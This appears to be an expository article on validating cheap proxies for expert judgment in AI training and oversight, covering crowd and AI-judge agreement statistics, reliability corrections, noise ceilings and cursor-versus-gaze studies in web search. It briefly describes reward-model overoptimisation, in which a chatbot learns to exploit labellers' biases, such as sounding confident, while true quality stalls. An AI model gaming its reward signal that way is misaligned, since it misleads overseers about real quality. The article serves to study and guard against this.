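# Validating cheap proxies for expensive human judgment in AI training and oversight

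## Cheap signals and expensive judgments in AI training

A program can check some AI outputs by running code or comparing a sum with the known answer. No such check exists for most of what people ask of a chatbot, so developers collect human judgments and use them to train and evaluate the system. The judgments that people trust most are slow and expensive because a specialist has to read the output closely and look things up. Developers therefore gather quicker signals in far larger numbers, such as clicks, thumbs-up ratings and the choices of crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. To find out whether a quick signal tracks the slow judgment it replaces, researchers run a validation study, in which they collect both on the same items and compare them.

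### What a judgment costs

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a lung infection in a child with cystic fibrosis, and the answer has eight sections. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, which averaged 8.1 sections.

The company that runs the chatbot learns something about this answer almost for free. The parent's clicks, scrolling and reading time are implicit feedback, which people give without trying to rate anything. A thumbs-up takes one deliberate press, and only some users give one. Neither signal requires medical knowledge.

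Paid judgments start at a few cents. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents per comment for crowd workers to label TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour, and the wage bill works out to roughly 19 seconds of work per comment. At the same wage, a 30-second comparison of two medical answers would cost about ten cents, but nobody reads two eight-section answers in that time. A worker who decides that quickly can take in length, layout and tone, but can hardly check a dose. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately hard query. Seven minutes at £9 an hour comes to about $1.40, which is close to the market price. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts one piece of human preference data at a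 dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars.

Doctors cost more still, depending on the task. Physicians rating AI-written summaries of patient records for *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) needed about ten minutes per summary, including the time to read the notes. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $9.17 per answer for clinicians to rate replies to Rwandan health workers. Checking an answer fact by fact is slower. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), doctors took about six minutes to verify each statement from AI-written medical conclusions, so checking ten statements would take about an hour. At the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners, that check would cost over a thousand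 times as much as the 30-second comparison.

### How human judgments enter an AI system

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the parent's question, and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Labelling screens often offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly train only on which answer the person preferred.

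Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of such pairs. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r. In the standard formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one has to look at the new answers. Some developers omit the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. This method, called direct preference optimisation, depends on the labels just as much.

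The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so no score inherently marks an answer as acceptable. The labels have the same limitation because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Researchers also use human judgments to evaluate finished models. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare work by AI models with work by human experts, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The researchers also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They still do not consider it a full substitute. Volume alone can make human grading impractical. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI-written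 search summaries on medical questions against 41,180 criteria that physicians wrote. An AI model did the grading, which would have taken nearly 700 hours by hand even at one minute per criterion.

Then there is oversight: a person reviews a model's work before anyone relies on it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert needs 404 minutes for one of their tasks and 109 minutes, at a cost of $86, to review a model's attempt. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft is not good enough, the expected time is

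M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the expert's own time for the task and w the share of drafts that pass. For GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, this gave 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is a saving of only a tenth. Better models raise w, but they leave R alone. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) draws the consequence: as long as an expert reviews every draft at this pace, the work can go at most 404/109, or 3.7, times faster, however good the model. Anyone who wants more than that has to make the review cheaper.

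Developers do not disclose how much human preference data goes into the newest models, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI labels in them unknown. But there are now two alternatives to human labels. An AI model can label a preference pair for less than a cent. Where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers train on the result of that check and need no preference label. A related method extends this kind of training to questions without a single right answer by having an AI model grade each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. RLHF, which dominated the discussion of chatbot training in early 2023, is now one stage among several and contributes mainly to style and to preferences that are hard to put into words.

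AI developers still use human labels, however. Lambert calls a contract for about $500,000 of preference data small, and says companies see such data as a competitive advantage. Nvidia has trained models on a mixture of human and AI labels. The advice to newcomers is to start with AI labels and expect to add human ones as their operations grow.

On price alone, the case for AI labels is strong. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human preference data, at an estimated $1.30 per pair, with AI-generated data, at one to two cents per pair, by training three small open models on equal budgets of each. At every matched budget up to $1,000, the AI-generated data did as well or better. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best AI-generated result on helpfulness, but none did on summarising. However, an AI judge, itself a cheap proxy for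 human judgment, decided which trained model was better. Two of the researchers had checked that judge on only 50 comparisons per task, and they agreed with it between 66% and 78% of the time.

### Proxy, reference and target

A proxy signal is a quick, cheap human signal used in place of a slower or more expensive judgment. Researchers check it against that judgment, called the reference judgment, which might be a doctor's careful verdict or an eye tracker's recording. The target is what we ultimately care about, and the reference judgment captures it only in part. For the parent's question, the proxy signal might be a crowd worker's choice, the reference judgment the doctor's hour of checking, and the target whether the answer is true and leads to good care for the child.

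These measures form a chain. A crowd label stands in for an expert's verdict, which stands in for real quality. In research on web search, mouse cursor position stands in for where a person is looking, and gaze stands in for attention, which no instrument records directly. Whether a measure is a proxy or a reference depends on the study. Gaze is the reference in a study of cursors but a proxy in a study of attention.

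A validation study tests the link between proxy and reference. It leaves the link between reference and target as it found it, and two fairly good links do not guarantee a good chain. If the proxy correlates with the reference at a, and the reference with the target at b, then the correlation between proxy and target can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If both correlations are 0.7, which is respectable for human judgments, this comes to −0.02. The proxy could correlate with the reference only through features unrelated to the target. For instance, a crowd worker and a hurried doctor might agree because they both like confident, well-organised answers.

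This is a real possibility in medicine, because doctors' verdicts are themselves imperfect. HealthBench is a large test of medical chatbots built on physicians' judgments, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagree on 22.5% of its cases. The two doctors who checked statements for Jung and colleagues agreed on whether a statement was correct 69% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness and some is honest difference of opinion, and agreement figures do not separate the two.

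Cecil and Freedman's study shows how much the quality of expert judgment depends on the way the expert works. A first group of annotators, made up of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, rated each chatbot answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. General practitioners and, separately, fact-checkers then judged the sections where the annotators had disagreed with one another or with an AI model. A single first-round annotator had caught only about a fifth of the sections with errors, measured against these later verdicts. The medical professionals caught the fewest, around 12%, perhaps because they could rely on memory while the others had to look up at least one source. This ranking is tentative because the groups saw different samples. The overall ratings were also a weak guide to errors. Their correlation with the share of faulty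 sections was −0.39, where a perfect rating would approach −1. Among answers of one or two sections in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "accurate".

The later verdicts are not definitive. The practitioners saw comments pointing to a supposed error before they settled on an answer, which may have swayed them, and when two of them judged the same section, they disagreed about a fifth of the time. The result still matters for choosing a reference, because a doctor's approval can reflect a general impression or an hour spent with the sources, and we may learn little about the errors from a proxy that matches the general impression.

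### Three uses of a proxy

People use proxy signals to compare models, decide whether a single output is acceptable, and train models. A signal can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

Comparing models is the use that tolerates the most error in a proxy, since errors can average out. Suppose a doctor would prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of questions, and a crowd worker matches the doctor's choice only 60% of the time, with mistakes that do not depend on which model wrote the answer. The crowd will then favour A on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of questions. Over 10,000 questions that is four standard errors away from an even split, so the labels identify the better model even though each one is only slightly better than chance. This result depends on the assumption that mistakes are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. Williams and colleagues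 measured how that assumption can fail, using AI models of 2025 as judges in place of people. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 3.4 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, against 1.2 for clinicians. Such a judge gives a long-winded model an advantage on every question, and adding questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. A proxy for comparing models therefore needs evidence that it ranks them in the same order as the reference does, including models that differ in style.

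The parent has only one answer, and averages over thousands of others are of little help in judging it. A decision about a single output requires evidence of how often the proxy passes answers that the reference would reject, and how serious the errors in those answers are. Overall agreement can hide these errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade GPT-5's failures by severity, about 3% counted as catastrophic, and a check that missed all of them would lose very little average agreement. The level of the scores matters too. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5, acting as judge, consistently scored answers lower than clinicians did. If it were equally strict with all models, their ranking would not change, but a clinic that released only answers above a fixed score would hold back many that its doctors would have passed.

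Using a proxy for training requires further validation, because training changes the answers that the proxy measures. A validation study compares proxy and reference on existing answers, while training pushes the model towards new answers that the proxy scores highly, on which the two may disagree. Scattered labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over many preference pairs, but the reward model learns biases that labellers share. If crowd workers mistake a confident tone for medical knowledge, for example, the chatbot will learn to sound more confident. With enough optimisation, the proxy's score keeps rising while the reference judgment stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The most direct evidence for this use comes from training a model on the cheap signal and having the expensive judges assess its answers.

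Studies relevant to these uses come from several fields. In web search and vision research, experimenters record cursor movements or mouse clicks and compare them with eye movements. More recent work looks for signs of preference in people's cursor movements, gaze and response times as they read AI answers. Other researchers give the same items to crowd workers and experts, or have the same people judge quickly, then slowly, then again. Companies compare their users' clicks and ratings with more careful assessments, and training experiments test what a model learns from the proxy.

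## What agreement between two sets of judgments can prove

The simplest result of a validation study is the share of items on which the proxy and the reference judgment match. Suppose a crowd worker and a doctor each choose the better of two chatbot answers to 100 medical questions, and they agree on 75. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about 50 questions, and two people with the same misconceptions could agree on all 100.

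### Agreement beyond chance

Linguists who hire people to label text have long corrected for lucky matches. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, survey the usual coefficients, the best known of which share one formula. If Ao is the observed agreement and Ae the agreement expected by chance, the coefficient is

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

This is the agreement the judges achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate Ae. Cohen's kappa uses how often each judge gives each label. If the worker and the doctor each choose the first answer half the time, random choices at those rates would match on half of the questions (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). An agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5),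 or 0.5. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate is wide, from about 0.33 to 0.67. James (2026) calls such intervals essential in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of answers contain a dangerous error. Two checkers who each flag 5% of answers at random, without reading them, will agree on about 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). Now suppose two checkers read 1,000 answers, both flag the same 20, and each flags another 20 that the other passed. They agree on 96% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.48, close to the half of each checker's flags that the other also raised. Artstein and Poesio defend the low score because even careless judges agree on most items when nearly everything falls under one label, so the useful test is whether they can agree on the rare cases.

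Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between judgments of the same item and De is the average disagreement between judgments drawn at random from the whole set. It works with any number of judges and with missing judgments. Researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", for example, neighbouring choices can count as a small disagreement and opposite ends as a large one. Alpha is usually close to kappa when all disagreements count equally. With unequal weights, the same labels can give different alphas, so readers need to know which weights were used.

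Many researchers treat 0.8 as good reliability and 0.67 as tolerable. These cut-offs go back to a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff, who offered the lower one very tentatively and later described 0.8 as a low standard. In medical diagnosis, researchers generally accept anything above 0.4. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". The kappa of 0.5 above would be acceptable in medical diagnosis but falls below both of Krippendorff's cut-offs, and neither convention depends on what the developer wants to do with the labels.

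Both coefficients also treat the two judges equally, but researchers running a validation study trust one judge more than the other, so it helps to report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The model was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its errors were therefore on the lenient side, which neither kappa nor alpha would show.

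### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement also reveals how often the judges are right. Suppose each question has two options, one of them correct, and two judges each choose correctly with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 73% therefore implies that each judge is right about 84% of the time. (The equation also has a solution at 16%, which we can rule out if the judges do better than guessing.) This result is useful because it needs no answer key and makes moderate agreement look less alarming.

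The inference fails when the judges share errors. For example, both might favour longer answers, leading them to the same wrong choice on a fifth of the questions. On the rest, they err independently and each is right 78.5% of the time. They then agree on all of the misleading fifth and on about 66% of the rest, which again comes to 73% overall, but each judge is now right on only 63% of the questions. Collecting more questions would make the agreement figure more precise but would not distinguish the two cases. Methods that estimate each crowd worker's accuracy from the pattern of agreement have the same problem.

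### Random and systematic error

Random error differs from one judge to the next, so averaging several judgments reduces it. Systematic error is common to the judges and remains however many judgments are averaged. A developer can therefore make up for the errors in cheap labels by buying more of them only to the extent that those errors are random.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, the probabilities that exactly three, four and five judges are right). If the judges instead all choose the same wrong answer on 20% of the items and are each right 87.5% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 70% (0.8 × 87.5%). But the majority is always wrong on that 20%, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many of these judges vote.

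| Judges voting | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a shared error on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 15 | 95% | just under 80% |

Here, two judges with independent errors agree on only 58% of items, while two with the shared error agree on 82.5%. If the correct answers and the judges' choices are both split evenly between the options, kappa is 0.16 for the first pair and 0.65 for the second. A developer who chose the group with higher agreement would therefore get the one with the lower ceiling on accuracy. Applying the formula for independent errors to that group would even give an accuracy of 90% for each of its judges.

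Shared errors do similar damage in training. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the coder's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels, because the mistakes contained no pattern for it to learn. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and it scored too well against the corrupted test labels because they contained the same overuse. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the items' features were only weakly related to their true labels.

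A reward model's high test accuracy may likewise partly reflect the crowd's bias if its training and test labels come from the same crowd. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree, where purely random mistakes should leave no association between their labels. This can expose a habit of one coder, such as always reading rhetorical questions as real ones, but not a habit both coders share, because they agree on the items it affects. Researchers need reference judgments from judges without the habit to find a shared one. Even a small set of such judgments lets them measure the error and, for some purposes, correct for it statistically.

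### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

When judges give scores instead of choosing between two options, researchers usually report a correlation. Random error in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of each set, which is the share of the variation in the scores that does not come from measurement error. Researchers can estimate reliability by collecting a second, independent set of ratings for the same items and correlating the two sets.

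The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904, which Schumacker (1996), in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives as

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

Suppose quick ratings from crowd workers correlate at 0.5 with doctors' ratings, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the workers' ratings and 0.8 for the doctors'. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.79. If the correction's assumptions hold, the workers and doctors respond to much the same qualities, and noise in the ratings accounts for much of the gap between 0.5 and a perfect correlation.

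A developer can use this to predict what repeated ratings would achieve. Averaging n independent ratings with reliability r gives a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), so four quick ratings per answer would raise the workers' reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected correlation with the doctors would rise to 0.79 × √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.63. Adding more answers with one rating each would make the estimate of the current 0.5 correlation more precise but would not raise the correlation itself.

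The correction does not improve the data, though, which is a good reason not to rely on the corrected figure. A developer who collects one quick rating per answer still has ratings that correlate at 0.5 with the doctors' ratings. Schumacker passes on this warning from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, who also advises against comparing corrected and uncorrected correlations directly. A more modest correction adjusts only for noise in the doctors' ratings. It gives a correlation of 0.5/√0.8, or 0.56, between the quick ratings as they are and doctors' ratings free of random error.

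The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological experiments with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80 between two tasks. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% exceeded 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Sampling error alone was enough to produce these impossible values, since the simulated errors closely matched the correction's assumptions. It may therefore be a simpler explanation for values above 1 than Schumacker's, which is that the errors are not random.

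Correcting for low reliability can also make a weak predictor look good. In research on hiring, a single predictor once explained roughly 16% of the variation in job performance at most, but many later studies reported between 16% and 36%. *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* (LeBreton, Scherer and James, 2015) attributes much of this apparent improvement to corrections that assume very unreliable measures of performance. For example, a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation. If the performance measure has a reliability of 0.5, the correction doubles that to 32% without any change in the predictor.

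Shared errors are the most serious problem for AI feedback. Spearman's formula requires the errors in the two sets of scores to be unrelated, and Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, show that related errors can inflate a correlation. In an extreme case, crowd workers respond to readability and doctors to medical accuracy, two unrelated qualities, but both groups also give extra credit to long answers. If each group's ratings contain one unit of variance from the quality it responds to, one from length and half a unit from random noise, their total variance is 2.5. The two sets share only the unit from length, so they correlate at 1/2.5, or 0.4. Asking the same people again would not reveal the problem, because they would reward length again. Their measured reliability would be 2/2.5, or 0.8, and Spearman's formula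 would raise the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the true correlation between readability and accuracy is zero.

### The noise ceiling

Because reference judges disagree with one another, even an ideal proxy cannot match them perfectly. The noise ceiling is the best score a proxy can be expected to reach given that disagreement. For correlations, it is the square root of the reference's reliability, so a proxy for the doctors' ratings above could reach at most √0.8, or about 0.89. Brain researchers commonly use noise ceilings, and vision scientists use them when predicting eye fixations. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) cautions that once a model reaches the ceiling, its remaining faults can't be found without more data.

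Many studies instead use the agreement between one human judge and the others as the ceiling. This measures typical human performance, and a good proxy can beat it. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency ratings of second-language speech from 80 raters. A single rater's scores correlated at only 0.62 with the average of all 80, but that average was so reliable that a perfect scoring system could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with it. For this reason, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports two ceilings, one for a typical rater and a stricter one for a model that recovers the raters' underlying consensus.

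The same distinction applies to choices between two options. If two equally accurate doctors agree 73% of the time and err independently, each is right about 84% of the time. A proxy that was always right would therefore match a single doctor on 84% of questions, more often than the doctors match each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, likewise found in simulations that a model can exceed the agreement between annotators. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a real example, in which the best AI judge reached a kappa of 0.620 on a dataset where the human figure was 0.562. That result is not suspicious, because with two equally accurate human judges, independent errors and balanced labels, a perfect judge would reach √0.562, or 0.75.

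A score above the ceiling is a warning sign, not evidence of extra accuracy. Suppose the doctors are right 84% of the time and a proxy agrees with one of them on 90% of questions. The proxy must then be giving the same wrong answer as that doctor on at least 6% of questions. This could happen if developers trained the proxy on the same doctors' ratings, or if the doctors saw its verdict before giving their own. The score may also only appear to exceed the ceiling because the sample was small or the ceiling was poorly estimated.

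A score just below the ceiling can also mislead if the reference judges share errors. The two judges in the earlier example agreed 73% of the time but were right on only 63% of questions because both favoured length. The usual calculation puts the ceiling at 84%. A proxy with the same bias toward length and no random error would be wrong on a fifth of questions but would match a judge on 83%, which looks almost ideal. A proxy that was always right would match a judge on only 63%.

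### Single items and whole rankings

Item-level agreement is how often the proxy and the reference give the same verdict on an item. Ranking agreement is how similarly they order a set of models. Either can be high while the other is low, as two invented examples show. In both, doctors and a proxy pass or fail answers from four models.

| Model | Noisy proxy: doctors pass | Noisy proxy: proxy passes | Biased proxy: doctors pass | Biased proxy: proxy passes |
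|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 56% | 90% | 85% |
| B | 70% | 54% | 89% | 86% |
| C | 60% | 52% | 88% | 91% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 87% | 92% |

The noisy proxy matches the doctors on only 60% of answers, as the crowd worker did in the earlier comparison of two models. Its mistakes are again unrelated to which model wrote the answer, so they narrow the gaps between the models' pass rates without changing how the models rank.

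The biased proxy agrees with the doctors on 95% of each model's answers but ranks the models in reverse order. Out of every 100 answers, it wrongly fails five from A, four from B and one from C, and wrongly passes one from B, four from C and five from D. The models are close enough in quality that this small bias reverses their order. The bias might come from writing style, for example if model A writes tersely and model D writes with more polish.

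More test items would not fix this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a limit for benchmarks that rely on a single AI judge, and the reasoning carries over to human judges. Let V be the variance in true quality between models and B the variance that comes from the judge's leanings towards particular models. As the number of items grows, other errors average out, but reliability cannot rise above

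V / (V + B)

If V is 4 and B is 1, the limit is 0.8. Using four judges with independent leanings would reduce B to 0.25 and raise the limit to 0.94, but the limit would stay at 0.8 if all four liked the same model's style.

Correlations also don't reflect how high the scores are, which matters when a clinic releases only answers that score above a fixed threshold. As James notes, two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one always scores higher than the other.

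### Wide and narrow ranges of quality

A correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how well the proxy measures them. Suppose a proxy rates answers on a ten-point scale and makes random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If the standard deviation of true quality is s, the correlation between the proxy and true quality is

s / √(s² + 1)

In a collection of answers that runs from dreadful to excellent, s, the spread in quality relative to the proxy's error, might be 2 and the correlation 0.89. Among good answers only, s might be 0.5 and the correlation 0.45. The correlation falls even though the proxy's error is the same, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

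If the errors follow a normal distribution, the proxy picks the better of two answers over 99% of the time when they are four points apart, but only 64% of the time when they are half a point apart. Such close pairs are common in training, because preference pairs often consist of two answers from the same model to the same prompt. A correlation measured on a mixture of weak and strong models would greatly overstate the accuracy of the labels on those pairs. Zhu cites work by Landesberg on the closely related task of picking the best of several answers to one prompt, which found that overall agreement between an AI judge and humans can be a misleading guide to how well the judge will choose.

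Measured reliability also depends on how much the answers vary. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in the number of checklist points they covered. As the answers became more varied, a standard measure of reliability rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Judges that erred on 10% and 20% of verdicts got almost the same coefficient, about 0.45, when the less accurate judge had the more varied answers. A low coefficient on similar answers therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad. A validation study that aims to predict performance in training should use pairs as close in quality as those the developer will train on, and state how much its answers vary.

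### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, while validity is its correctness by the standard that matters, which here is the target. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers whose repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C and 0.4 °C. The first is more reliable, and would remain so even if its scale were printed two degrees too high, which would make every reading wrong.

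Human annotators can also agree perfectly and share the same misconception, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out in a discussion of AI in education. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. If annotators disagree, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. A proxy's individual judgments can be unreliable and still meet the reliability requirement when averaged, provided the errors are mostly random.

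Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the judges reached their verdicts separately. Krippendorff's rules, which Artstein and Poesio summarise, require at least three judges who work independently of one another and follow written instructions fixed in advance. Judges who discuss hard cases and settle them by vote will agree more, but their agreement no longer shows that other people would reach the same verdicts. Experts who have worked together for years pose a similar problem because they may agree for reasons that are not in the instructions.

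Evidence of validity has to come from judges who are likely to make different mistakes. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two will agree less often than a pair of like-minded analysts, but when both recommend buying a stock, the investor has better reason to trust the advice.

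## Cursor and eye movements recorded together in web search

Researchers can directly test cursor movement as a cheap proxy for attention in web search, because they can record a person's cursor and eye movements at the same time. A few lines of code on a results page can log the cursor movements of millions of people at home, whereas eye tracking needs a laboratory. *Measurement and Modeling of Eye-mouse Behavior* (Navalpakkam, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2013) puts the price of a commercial eye tracker at $15,000 or more. Search companies would therefore like to infer attention from the cursor, much as they already infer preferences from clicks.

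### Matching the two recordings

Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, used a typical set-up. Thirty-eight people each carried out 32 tasks on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and 36 of them yielded complete data. Half the tasks were to find a particular web page and half to find a fact. An eye tracker recorded gaze about every 20 milliseconds, to within 16 pixels, or roughly one line of text. A separate log stored the cursor's position about every 100 milliseconds. Readings from the two devices seldom fell at the same instant, so the researchers estimated the gaze position at the time t of each cursor reading from the gaze readings just before and just after it:

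x = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀) × (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

For example, if the gaze moved from 400 to 420 pixels in 20 milliseconds, a cursor reading 5 milliseconds into that interval is paired with a gaze position of 405 pixels. The researchers dropped cursor readings that fell between gaze readings more than 100 milliseconds apart.

Cursor and eye recordings have to match in position as well as time, or an error in the study can look like a weakness of the proxy. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva, 2025) describes AdSERP, a public collection of 2,776 searches by 47 people. Its eye tracker measured positions on a screenshot of the page, while its cursor script measured them on the underlying document, which was about 10% larger. In *AllSERP*, Edmonds (2026) labeled the previously unlabeled parts of these pages, and at first compared the two sets of positions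 without converting them. After the conversion, 26 of the 29 clicks that had seemed to land on Google's "People also ask" boxes turned out to belong to the search result just above. The median distance between a click and the closest point of gaze in the preceding 1.5 seconds fell from 129 to 76 pixels.

### Three ways of using the cursor

Rodden, Fu and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Mouse Coordination Patterns on Web Search Results Pages*, recruited 32 people to search with Google but could use data from only 25, because of calibration problems with the eye tracker. For each visit to a results page, they drew the paths of the eye and the cursor over a picture of the page, and two of them inspected the drawings. Often the cursor stayed put until the person moved it to click. The researchers therefore looked more closely at seven tasks that had no single target result, such as shopping to one's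 own taste. With one page visit per person and task, this gave 175 visits. In 78 of them, people used the cursor actively while they read and decided, in one or more of three ways:

- In 56 visits, they moved it down the page, level with the text they were reading.
- In 28 visits, they left it on the most promising result so far while their eyes went on to other results.
- In 18 visits, they ran it along a line of text as they read.

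Active cursor use would be rarer across all the tasks, since people finished the simpler ones with a quick click near the top of the page. When people mark a promising result with the cursor, its position is a poor guide to gaze but possibly a good guide to preference. A validation study that compared the cursor only with gaze would count those moments as errors.

### When the cursor is a good stand-in for gaze

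Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, found that the cursor and gaze were on average 178 pixels apart on results pages and 215 pixels apart on the pages people opened from them. The researchers called the cursor closely related to gaze. A year later, Huang, White and Buscher used the same recordings to study when the cursor is a good stand-in for gaze, and found that this depended heavily on what people were doing with the cursor.

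| Cursor behaviour | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Still for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
| Moving while the person examines the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
| In the second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |
| At the click | – | 74 pixels |

Cursor position indicated where people were looking fairly well around a click, but poorly for most of the remaining time. Unlike a steady gaze, which usually indicates interest, a still cursor usually means the person is looking elsewhere.

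The cursor also lagged behind gaze for every participant. On average, gaze was closer to where the cursor would be 700 milliseconds later than to where it was at that moment. The best-fitting delay varied from 250 milliseconds for one person to over a second for others. Even after allowing for a 700-millisecond delay, the two were not close together. The root-mean-square distance between them (an average that gives large gaps extra weight) was 229 pixels.

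The average distance between cursor and gaze varied more between people than between tasks. Averages for individual people ranged from about 130 to 280 pixels, with a standard deviation of 33.9. Averages for individual tasks ranged from about 150 to 220 pixels, with a standard deviation of 20.2. Neither age nor gender had a statistically significant effect, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest one. A website's owner therefore can't tell in advance whether a new visitor's cursor will stay near their gaze.

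Asking when a proxy is informative, rather than how well it correlates overall, is useful well beyond web search. An overall correlation combines informative and uninformative moments, and may describe neither. If the proxy itself shows which moments are informative, a developer can keep those without paying for the expensive measurement. A cursor log shows when the cursor is still, so the developer could ignore those periods, but that would discard 59% of the recorded time, including much of the reading that comes before a decision.

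Huang and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted gaze from the cursor's position, the time since its last movement, the time since the page had loaded, and where the cursor went next. They tested it on each of the 36 people in turn, after fitting it to the other 35. The root-mean-square error fell from 236.6 pixels for the cursor position alone to 181.1 pixels, a reduction of 23.5%. Without the cursor's later movements, which are unavailable in real time, the reduction was 21.3%.

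Most of the gain was in predicting horizontal gaze position, but vertical position shows which search result a person is reading. The vertical error fell only from 145 to 130 pixels, or about 10%, and 130 pixels is nearly eight lines of text. Part of the horizontal gain may also come from learning where people generally look on a results page, rather than from the cursor. The time since the page loaded was the most important predictor of horizontal gaze, and the model's predictions often stayed near the centre of the screen.

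### Single moments and averages

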